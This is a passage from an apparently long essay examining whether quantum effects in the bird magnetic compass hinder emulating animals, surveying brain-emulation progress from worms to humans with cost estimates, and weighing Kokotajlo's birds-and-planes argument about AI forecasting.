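In this formula, δB is the sensor's uncertainty about the field, V is its volume, τ is the measuring time, and μ₀ is the magnetic constant. The right side is ħ, the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The paper assumes, based on several published estimates, that birds can detect changes of about 0.3 microteslas. For a single radical pair that measures for 10 microseconds, the left side is then about five millionths of ħ. One molecule therefore cannot be that precise, and the bird would have to pool signals from at least 200,000 cryptochromes. With exactly that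 number, the compass would work at the quantum limit. The left side is about three million times ħ for a chain of magnetic iron particles and about 10^26 times ħ for induction, which the paper calls "purely classical".

Their analysis shows how much Heninger's argument depends on which sensor birds have, although it doesn't establish which one that is, and it measures a sensor's precision, not how hard the sensor is to simulate. If a bird senses the field by induction, a modeller can describe the sensor with nineteenth-century physics. The iron in the liver involves quantum mechanics, as all magnets do, but a modeller could probably summarise it with a single number for how strongly it magnetises.

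The radio-wave evidence comes from songbirds, but the evidence for the ear and the liver comes from pigeons, which Heninger cites as exceptional navigators. In 2023 he wrote of an "increasing consensus" that quantum mechanics is involved. Three years later, Hore, whose work the European Research Council funds through its QuantumBirds project, still describes the mechanism as "largely unresolved". Radical pairs remain the best explanation of the songbird compass, mainly because of the frequency results, but they are not established, least of all in pigeons.

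### What the calculation costs

Suppose the songbird compass does use radical pairs. Each electron spin has two basic states, and so does each nucleus of the simplest magnetic kind, such as hydrogen. Two electrons with n such nuclei therefore have 4 × 2^n combined states, and a quantum calculation has to track a number for each one. The last column of this table assumes 16 bytes per number.

| Nuclei (n) | Combined states | Memory for one list |
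|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 64 bytes |
| 10 | 4,096 | 66 kilobytes |
| 20 | about 4.2 million | 67 megabytes |
| 45 | about 1.4 × 10^14 | 2.3 petabytes |

This growth is much slower than what Heninger described for particles that can move, where ten particles needed 10^60 values, because a spin has only a few possible states while a particle can be almost anywhere. Still, the radical pair in cryptochrome interacts with more than 20 nuclei. They start out pointing in random directions, so a single list of values isn't enough, and the modeller has to average over all the starting arrangements or a fair sample of them.

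In *Quantum mechanical spin dynamics of a molecular magnetoreceptor*, Lindoy, Fay and Manolopoulos (2020) did the calculation for the last row of the table. They studied a synthetic molecule with 45 hydrogen nuclei, which responds to magnetic fields as weak as the earth's when chilled to about −160 °C. They estimated that brute force could handle only about 20 nuclei. To include all 45, they replaced the 45 different nuclear couplings with a few groups of identical ones, chosen to preserve the overall distribution. Spins with identical couplings combine in a regular way, which splits the calculation into many small ones. They then increased the number of groups until the answer stopped changing, which took seven to nine groups, depending on the field. The calculation left out some real effects, including how surrounding motion gradually disturbs the spins.

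They also tried a semiclassical method, which needs less computation and treats each spin as an ordinary arrow turning in space. The best version captured "essentially all of the relevant physics". If that were also true of cryptochrome, one could reasonably say that the bird's compass needs hardly any quantum mechanics.

But Fay, Lindoy and colleagues (2020) concluded in *How quantum is radical pair magnetoreception?* that an accurate simulation of the compass seems to need full quantum mechanics. They modelled two possible radical pairs in cryptochrome and calculated how the amount of reaction product varied with the direction of the magnetic field. The better semiclassical methods came close to the exact answer when the two electrons did not influence each other, but every semiclassical method did badly when they interacted with a strength that the researchers considered realistic. In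 one model, the methods put the minimum of the curve 15 to 30 degrees away from its true position, a serious error for a compass. The comparison used a field about 20 times stronger than the earth's to make the results easier to compute.

This supports Heninger's claim that the compass needs a quantum description, if it uses radical pairs. It also shows that such a description takes a lot of computation. Fay and colleagues handled 14 nuclei with interacting electrons by sampling 1,280 random starting points, but simulating 22 nuclei was impractical. They had ranked the nuclei roughly by the strength of their influence, so the ones they left out probably matter less. Getting a reasonably accurate answer requires a hard research calculation on a molecule, but this is a tiny job compared with emulating the rest of the bird.

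### Replacing the molecule with a table

Heninger acknowledges that the rest of the bird responds only to how much of each product the reaction makes. The modeller could therefore work out these amounts in advance and store them by the direction and strength of the field, instead of repeating the calculation.

A table with steps of one degree, about the precision some researchers have estimated for the compass, needs at most 180 × 360 = 64,800 entries to cover every direction in space. Covering the earth's field from 25 to 65 microteslas in steps of one microtesla multiplies this by 41, to about 2.7 million numbers, or 11 megabytes at four bytes each. These figures only show the scale, and a smooth curve could probably be stored with far fewer entries. The bird's head moves slowly compared with a reaction that lasts microseconds, so the field is practically steady during each reaction, and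 the table would give the right answer from moment to moment.

Strictly speaking, a table imitates the molecule and doesn't emulate it, but every emulation above the quantum level imitates some of its parts in this way. A model of a neuron's electrical activity, for example, summarises each ion channel by how readily it opens at a given voltage, without following the channel's atoms. If that model still counts as an emulation, it is hard to see why one that uses a table for cryptochromes should not.

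The table's one real weakness is in handling radio waves, which would need extra entries for frequency and strength. A modeller couldn't fill these in from current theory, because it predicts almost no effect from fields that reliably disorient real birds. The modeller would have to measure the effect in blackcaps and add it by hand.

The problem is even smaller for an emulation of the brain alone, because the proposed compass is in the retina, outside the brain. The modeller can supply its signal as an input, just as a camera could supply what the bird sees. The difficulty is that researchers don't know what the signal looks like, and it would travel along a different nerve depending on whether it came from the eye, the ear or the liver. They need recordings from neurons more than a bigger quantum calculation.

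Someone who wants an AI to navigate like a bird, without emulating one, can install an electronic magnetometer. Kominis and Gkoudinakis note that magnetometers based on atomic vapour can detect fields of about one femtotesla, a billionth of a microtesla, while they estimate that animals can detect about 0.3 microteslas. These instruments are much bigger than a protein and measure for longer, but neither difference is likely to matter for a drone. A magnetometer alone won't supply the bird's sense of where it is, or its ability to combine its compass with cues from stars and smells. Those abilities may well be hard to reproduce, but the quantum mechanics of cryptochrome isn't evidence that they are.

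### If all chemistry is quantum, why single out the compass?

A commenter on Heninger's post objected that quantum mechanics is essential to everything in a bird. Atoms would not be stable without it, and every chemical bond needs it for an exact description. A bird contains a vast number of molecular interactions, each of which would require solving a quantum equation for many particles, so the work for the compass would be tiny by comparison. The compass is unusual in how long its delicate quantum motion lasts. The commenter did not think this was relevant to AI unless birds had something like quantum computers inside them, which seemed incredibly unlikely. One of the two colleagues Heninger quoted at the top of the post agreed that this was more or less his own objection.

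The best defence of Heninger is that a modeller can average away one kind of quantum mechanics more easily than the other. Chemists can describe most reactions by a rate measured in a laboratory, without solving any quantum equation. Another commenter suggested that some parts of an organism might keep working under approximate physics while others failed at once, because they depend on details the approximation leaves out. The compass is a plausible example, since a model with one fixed rate for the cryptochrome reaction would produce a bird with no magnetic sense.

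Yet the correction is small. The reaction needs a rate that varies with the direction and strength of the magnetic field, instead of a single fixed rate. The commenter seems right that this adds almost nothing to the difficulty of emulating the whole bird. The compass is no reason to stop believing that cells can be modelled by rates and concentrations, with one exception.

Heninger's stronger argument is that there may be other exceptions, too complicated for biologists to have found. They could find the compass because it is simple, with one pair of electrons, one external field, and two products. On this view, the compass shows that living things use such effects, but the lack of more complicated known cases is little evidence that none exist.

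Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that some important part of a bird depends on quantum effects that no simple table can summarise. She thinks birds are twice as likely to have a quantum compass if the claim is true, so accepting that they have one raises her estimate to about 18%. But biologists have not found any part that fits the claim. If they had only a 5% chance of finding such a part by now, assuming it exists, her estimate falls only to about 17%. If they had a 50% chance, it returns to 10%. Heninger is therefore right that the failure to find harder cases is weak evidence against them when they are hard to find.

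The weak point is the factor of two. Biologists had an unusual reason to look for electron spins in the compass, because birds respond to a magnetic field and spins are one of the few things in a cell that such a weak field can affect. There is no similar clue for singing or cracking nuts. Finding a spin-based sensor for magnetism is therefore only weak evidence that these other abilities depend on spins, somewhat as finding a light-sensitive molecule in the eye is weak evidence about the liver or the wing. A factor much closer to one seems more reasonable, and it would hardly raise the estimate.

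A hidden quantum effect would also have to depend on many inputs to make emulation much harder. The table for the compass is small because the reaction depends on only a few. A quantum process with ten independent inputs, each with a hundred possible values, would need a table of 10^20 entries, so a modeller might have to run the quantum calculation inside the emulation. There is no sign of such a process in birds.

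The radio-wave puzzle is the closest thing to evidence for Heninger's suspicion. After fifty years of research on radical pairs, the standard theory predicts the right frequencies but is off by a factor of thousands or millions on the strength of the effect. A separate sensor based on induction might explain this without new quantum physics. Or the radical pair may behave in a living bird in a way no one has seen in a test tube. In that case, researchers would have missed something about quantum biology even in the molecule they have studied most.

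Hore proposes a test that could distinguish between these possibilities. Replacing some atoms in CRY4a with other isotopes would change the magnetism of their nuclei, which should change the frequencies that disturb the radical pair. If the frequencies that disorient the birds also shifted, radio waves would almost certainly be acting on the compass itself, and emulating it would require physics that nobody has worked out yet. If those frequencies stayed the same, the radio waves would more likely be acting on a separate sensor.

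## How far has emulation got with worms, flies, mice and humans?

Researchers have not yet fully emulated a worm with 300 neurons. They still need to know how strongly one neuron affects another, which chemicals reach it, and how its connections change as the animal learns. These details are much coarser than quantum physics, so emulation projects are far from the point where electron spins would make a difference.

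### Recordings, wiring and a fitted model

To emulate a brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers need to record the activity of neurons in a living animal, map the wiring of its brain after death, and fit a computer model to both. The model then has to control a body, real or simulated, because what an animal does next depends on what it senses as a result of its last movement.

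Researchers usually record activity with electrodes or with proteins that glow when a neuron is active. To map the wiring, they cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice under an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a slow job known as proofreading.

The model is a set of equations for how neurons respond to each other. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

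τ × dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V_rest) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × sⱼ(t)

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, which drifts back to its resting value V_rest over a time τ. Signals sⱼ from other neurons, each multiplied by a connection strength wᵢⱼ, push the voltage up or down. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, and the number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates the size of wᵢⱼ. But electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine τ, the threshold, or the actual strength of a given synapse.

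Computing power is a smaller problem, at least for small animals. Ordinary consumer hardware can run a model of the worm, and Schons (*Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026) thinks a gaming computer could run simple models of all the neurons in a fly. He thinks we lack good emulations mainly because we don't have enough data to set the models' parameters, which number at least in the hundreds for even a single simple neuron.

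The recordings are especially incomplete. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. They last minutes to hours, and most sample too slowly to detect individual spikes.

Even a complete recording might not be enough to set the parameters. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off, usually with light, and see how the others respond.

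The most useful data would combine activity and wiring from the same animal. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019. When he wrote, the team was still proofreading the wiring and expected to finish in 2026.

### The worm: forty years with a wiring diagram

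*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough for the task, so they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. Critics of emulation often cite the worm, because biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years and still have no complete working emulation.

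Part of the explanation is that the 1986 map combined data from several worms. Later studies found that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. It is unclear how much these differences matter to a model.

A bigger problem is that the wiring doesn't show how signals travel. In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured signalling between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating neurons with light and watching the others respond. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm accounts for them.

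The worm's neurons are also hard to record. The worm bends into loops as it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and no existing algorithm can follow all its neurons as it moves. Most of these neurons seem to send graded signals rather than spikes, often with only small changes in voltage. Scientists have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began simulating the whole animal in 2011, had to estimate many of the missing values from other species.

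In a 2024 study, Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. From the rate at which more data reduced the error, they estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This approach predicts neural activity without trying to reproduce its causes, so an emulation might need other kinds of data as well.

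The most complete model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It represents 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body moves through a simulated fluid, and what it senses there affects the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical source much as a real one does. When the modellers removed the synapses, it had trouble moving forward, which suggests that its movement depended partly on the wiring.

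However, the modellers could check only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. Many different settings might produce similar activity, so BAAIWorm could behave correctly even if its settings are wrong. It also lacks more than half of a real worm's neurons and does little besides zigzagging.

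Work on the worm suggests that a map of spiking neurons is too coarse for emulation. A model that included neuropeptides would have to track chemical concentrations. That is level 6 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, at the fine end of the range that most people at their workshop expected.

### The fly: feeding, grooming and a disputed upload

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult female's brain in 2024. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used the diagram to build a model of the whole brain, with about 50 million synaptic connections. They used integrate-and-fire neurons and inferred whether each one excites or inhibits its neighbours from the neurotransmitter it probably releases.

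To test the model, the researchers switched on the digital neurons that respond to sugar. The activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and the firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced activity involved in grooming the antennae. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, socialise, learn or sing. Still, wiring and very crude neurons can be enough to reproduce simple reflexes, which is evidence against the idea that every animal behaviour needs a very detailed model.

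In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company said it had connected a complete brain emulation, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. In the company's video, a fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust, and eats. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, is also one of the five people who wrote the 2025 report on the field with Zanichelli.

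The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The 2024 brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. A few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain set the fly's speed and direction, or start it grooming or feeding.
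4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body. Eon uses only a handful, which it compares to the steering wheel and pedals of a car. Separate software that learned to imitate how real flies walk controls the legs. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each brain signal affects the body. The simulated fly has a model of the visual system, but the company calls its output "decorative" because it hardly influences behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

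Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded with a preprint about a "digital sphinx". According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the group connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked.

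Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that any random network attached to the body in this way might make it walk, and that Eon had not published enough to show that its model does better. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested checking whether a randomly wired brain could produce the same behaviour. Shiu conceded that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

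The Transmitter says that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes software trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. In either case, the criticism applies to the walking, because the ability to move six legs came from training instead of the connectome. It is weaker against the feeding and grooming, where activity has to pass through the fly's wiring from particular sensory neurons to particular outputs. A randomly wired brain would probably fail at this, but Cowley's test would show whether it does.

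The missing link between brain and body may now be easier to supply. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, which *Nature* published in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits throughout the body jointly coordinate behaviour. If so, Eon's walking software replaces circuits that coordinate much of a real fly's behaviour, and an emulation would have to include them.

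### The mouse: from billions of dollars to perhaps $100 million

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's. The largest piece researchers have reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. They have proofread only a small fraction of those neurons. Existing models cover single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

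Estimates of what a complete mouse connectome would cost have fallen dramatically. Schons recounts that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, put the imaging at $200–300 million and the proofreading at a further $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project might take 17. Schons now sees a path to finishing in about five years for $100 million, for three reasons:

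- Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge brain tissue up to twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses.
- E11 Bio, a nonprofit, has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to follow.
- PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 reduces it to $90–260 million. Adding Wellcome's imaging costs brings the total to roughly $300–550 million, so getting to $100 million would require much cheaper imaging and a further cut in proofreading costs. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and later ones in the tens of millions, which fits this calculation better.

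Even that would be far below current prices. Schons says that proofreading a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. A $100 million connectome would allow only about $1.40 per neuron for all the work, including proofreading. There is some precedent for such a fall, since the cost per reconstructed neuron dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. But mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, and one can take over 40 hours to proofread.

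Recording the mouse's brain activity may be harder than mapping its wiring. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons roughly 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that capturing every neuron at the speed of its spikes would take 14 billion measurements per second, 700 times as many. To map wiring, researchers can cut up a dead brain and image it for years, but they have to record activity in a living brain, which they can't cut up and which light doesn't penetrate very far. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

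They propose learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that relationship to predict the activity of a mouse's neurons from their shape, connections and molecules. Schons considers this promising but speculative. If it fails, a complete mouse connectome would leave emulators in much the same position as the worm connectome did in 1986.

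### The human: every neuron, but not the right wiring

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used for AI. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, so the run would have taken about ten hours.

The number of neurons makes this simulation sound closer to an emulation than it was. Nobody has a human connectome, so the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. The simulation mainly tested whether computers can handle a network this large. The largest piece of human brain anyone has scanned at the level of synapses is about one cubic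 millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The Fudan simulation was slow mostly because the chips spent their time waiting for signals from each other. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take 1–3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations per second, or around 20,000 GPUs. The memory alone would fill between 12,500 and 37,500 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip that holds 80 gigabytes. The Fudan team already used 14,000 chips, so this is within reach of a large data centre. More detailed neurons would require more hardware, and the chips would still have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up.

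Estimates of computing speed are much less certain than estimates of memory. For a mouse, Schons gives 5 to 10 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), while the report he wrote with Zanichelli gives about 0.1. Both put the memory at 1–2 terabytes.

### Why a model with fixed connections cannot learn

Schons thinks any adequate emulation must include the changes that activity makes to the wiring. In BAAIWorm and the fly models, the connection strengths wᵢⱼ stay the same however long the model runs. Real animals store much of what they learn by changing these strengths. A male fruit fly remembers being rejected by a female, and flies of both sexes stop reacting to a stimulus that keeps repeating. A model with fixed connections can hold information briefly in the activity of its neurons, but loses it once that activity dies down.

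To learn, the model needs a second rule, which changes the connections:

change in wᵢⱼ = L(activity of i, activity of j, chemical signals, recent history)

In one well-known learning rule, a connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. Such a rule is easy to program, but it is much harder to find out whether it is right for each kind of synapse and whether it still holds after days or weeks of normal life.

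The methods that show every synapse require a dead brain, so they can't measure the same synapses before and after an animal learns something. Recordings from living animals can span a longer period, but they usually cover fewer neurons. In one fruit fly study, researchers recorded a small number of neurons for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week. Such recordings also measure neurons' activity, which is only indirect evidence of how their connections have changed.

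Slow changes are a particular problem because they depend on hormones, gene activity and newly made proteins, most of which a wiring map leaves out. Expansion microscopy can label some of the relevant molecules, but Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds of different labels to predict a neuron's activity accurately.

Small mistakes in the rule could also add up. If an error strengthened a connection by an extra 0.1% every hour, the connection would be about 2.7 times as strong as it should be after six weeks, and the neurons it affects would change their own connections in response to the wrong signals. Brains have ways of keeping their activity stable that might limit the damage, but a modeller would have to reproduce those accurately too.

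Learning rules may therefore be the hardest part of emulation. But the rules probably vary less between individuals than the wiring does, so scientists might have to work them out only once for each type of synapse and could then reuse them in every emulation of that species.

This problem matters for birds because a young pigeon has to learn where its home is. An emulation with fixed connections could at best repeat routes that the original bird already knew. If the learning rules depend on which proteins a synapse contains, emulating them would require something like level 7 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. Learning seems a better reason than the magnetic compass to expect that emulating a bird would take more detail than its neurons and wiring, because learning affects most of what a bird does and nobody has a small lookup table that could replace it.

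### How much it might cost, and when

Schons gives estimates for three stages and calls the mouse and human estimates optimistic. Both assume that researchers first succeed with a fly or a larval fish.

| Emulation | Estimated cost | Estimated date | With his error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with under a million neurons | About $100 million | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | None given |
| First convincing mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
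| First human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Estimated dates for a human emulation range from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. A forecaster could use this range to estimate the chance that emulation produces general AI by a given year. The emulation could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Schons's optimistic budget is lower, but it seems to depend on further technical progress, because when he scales up from the mouse, he gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone, which is more than that budget allows for the whole emulation.

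He bases the dates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts, and calls those for the first stage partly guesses. Funding could change the dates considerably, because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons doubts that AI will speed up progress as much as some readers might expect. It is already making proofreading much faster, but researchers still have to preserve, stain and image physical tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do much of that work.

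His estimates are for a generic brain, because the first models will almost certainly combine data from many animals or people. A generic brain is enough for Heninger's argument. But none of the five species in the 2025 report is a bird, and recording methods often don't transfer from one species to another. Some animals lack the genetic tools for making neurons glow, some can't tolerate being held still under a microscope, and some have neurons too deep for light to reach. A pigeon's brain is also much closer in size to a mouse's than to a fly's. Whether or not its compass works, a whole bird emulation probably won't come much before a mouse emulation unless somebody makes birds a priority.

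## Did engineers need to copy birds in order to fly?

The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. More than 120 years later, nobody can emulate a pigeon, and the worm and mouse projects suggest that nobody will for some time. Anyone in 1900 who expected powered flight to take as long as emulating a bird would have been wrong by over a century.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that forecasters make the same mistake about brains when they point to something complicated in the brain and conclude that transformative AI must be far away. He considers the brain's complexity "almost zero evidence" for that conclusion. If he is right, learning that animals are hard to emulate should lower a forecast only by ruling out or lengthening the emulation route, as in the two-route formula, and should leave the chances of the other routes roughly unchanged.

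### Why a brain would look complicated either way

Kokotajlo presents the dispute as a conversation between two characters. Shorty, who expects AI soon, thinks an artificial neural network mainly needs size and training time. The milestone he watches for is enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain for the length of a human lifetime. After that, he expects the remaining details to take a few years. Longs replies that brains and artificial networks differ in many ways. Brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, which traces errors backwards to adjust each connection. The chemistry inside neurons and the glial cells around them may also matter. Longs adds that evolution needed billions of generations to produce humans.

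Kokotajlo then moves the conversation to the late 1800s. Shorty now says a flying machine needs an engine with enough power for its weight. Longs objects that birds flap, that air seeping between their feathers may be important, and that nobody knows how they soar without flapping or steer without crashing. These were reasonable points about birds, but they didn't prevent people from building planes.

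The main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose that a fairly simple network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo asks whether human brains would look any different in that world, and answers that they wouldn't, for five reasons:

1. Evolved creatures are usually hard to understand, even where a simple design would work. People watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon, and few of them realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways.
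2. A brain ten times bigger would need ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile, and be very hard to give birth to. Evolution would favour clever tricks that get the same abilities out of a smaller brain.
3. Ten times as much training would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten or have an accident. Inborn instincts are safer.
4. Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so its search for refinements costs nothing extra.
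5. A very capable brain with no instincts wouldn't reliably pursue survival and reproduction. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity serves to direct an animal towards those goals and adds little to its abilities.

The second and third reasons seem the most convincing, because engineers mostly don't face the pressures they describe. A human brain uses about 20 watts, around a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A brain that used ten times as much power would nearly triple the food a resting person needs, whereas 200 watts is trivial for a computer. The fifth reason is more of a guess, and Kokotajlo qualifies it with "perhaps".

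He adds that more computing power can replace some of the cleverness. It lets engineers search through more designs, and it makes the search easier because a bigger network trained for longer can do well with a worse design. He doesn't claim that scaling up will fix every failed design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

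His example of a crude design that brute force would make work was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and he conceded the mistake. Strong motors made small drones with several rotors possible, but these drones can fly only because electronics correct their balance many times a second.

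### Engines, muscles and a factor of ten

Kokotajlo's account of flight centers on the power-to-weight ratio, an engine's power divided by its mass. He guessed that people had learned to fly shortly after their engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Partway through his first draft, he looked it up and found that the Wrights' engine was close to bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The resulting graph shows that engines improved over time and that the first flights came at about the time engines matched birds.

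The data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was about half of that. The bird figure comes from one species, though he doubts that others differ enough to change the conclusion.

One critic complained in an online discussion that the example was wrong by an order of magnitude, apparently meaning that engines and bird muscle differed about tenfold in power when people first flew. Kokotajlo's caveats can't explain a gap that large. He considers bird muscles only twice or half as powerful, and the problem with locomotives doesn't affect the Wrights' petrol engine. The disagreement is therefore about the data, and probably depends on which bird one measures and how hard it is working.

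A defender of the example replied that an error of this size would be fine, since a forecast of transformative AI that came within a factor of ten would be better than one from any other method he knew of. How much such an error matters depends on how fast the quantity is growing. If the computing power used to train the largest AI models quadruples each year, a factor of ten is about 20 months of progress. If an engine's power-to-weight ratio doubles every ten years, a factor of ten is 33 years, and a forecast that far off would have told people little about when planes would arrive.

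The choice of animal could also introduce a roughly tenfold error. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle, even at its peak, has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A Victorian who wanted to power a flying machine could have used either as the benchmark for an engine.

### What the Wrights borrowed

Kokotajlo had heard that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and tested their ideas quickly, for example in a wind tunnel. He concluded from the graph that insight and experiment explained why they, rather than someone else, invented the aeroplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines.

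The history partly supports him. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed only a little more than the Wrights' engine of about 12. This much better engine did not make up for a worse aircraft, which fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. On the other hand, two teams tried to fly within days of each other, as one would expect if light engines had only recently made flight possible.

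The main idea the Wrights borrowed from birds concerned balance rather than power. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards and thought that they recovered their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers built wings that a pilot could twist with cables, and by 1902, before they had an engine, they could steer a glider well. In a 1901 lecture in Chicago, Wilbur had told engineers that once people could balance and steer a flying machine, the remaining difficulties would be minor.

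The Wrights solved control without an engine, which counts against the idea that more power makes every other problem easier. Kokotajlo answers that control "turned out to be insufficiently difficult" to delay flight for long. That is fair in hindsight, because the Wrights needed only a few years, but it would have been much less obvious in 1896, when the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after losing control of his glider.

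Engineers ignored most of the rest of the bird. A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward, whereas the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flapped, partly because animals can't grow propellers. A careful biologist might well have mistaken flapping for a requirement of flight. Aircraft designers soon replaced even the twisting wing with hinged flaps.

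So the engineers did copy the general shape of a wing and a way of keeping level. Artificial neural networks have a similar relationship to brains. Their designers took from biology the idea of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and left out nearly everything that makes the worm and the fly so hard to emulate.

### What birds still do better

Birds can still do many things that planes can't. They take off from a branch or a patch of mud, repair their own wings, and find their fuel as they go. A hummingbird can hold its position in gusts that would be dangerous for a much larger aircraft. Kokotajlo's favourite example is energy efficiency, because birds depend on it and he thinks early planes were far less efficient.

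AI Impacts estimated the efficiency of several early aircraft by distance flown per unit of energy and by mass times distance per unit of energy. The last column converts the second measure into the energy needed to move one kilogram one kilometre.

| Aircraft | Distance per kilojoule | Mass × distance per joule | Energy per kilogram-kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.08–0.17 m | 0.02–0.06 kg·m | 17–50 kJ |
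| Wright Model B (1910) | 0.10–0.21 m | 0.036–0.12 kg·m | 8–28 kJ |
| Vickers Vimy (1917) | 0.025–0.050 m | 0.081–0.25 kg·m | 4–12 kJ |

The two measures rank the aircraft differently. The Vimy, a large bomber, flew the shortest distance per kilojoule but was about four times as efficient as the Flyer at moving mass. A comparison with birds has to account for mass, because a small bird flies farther per kilojoule than any aircraft just by being light.

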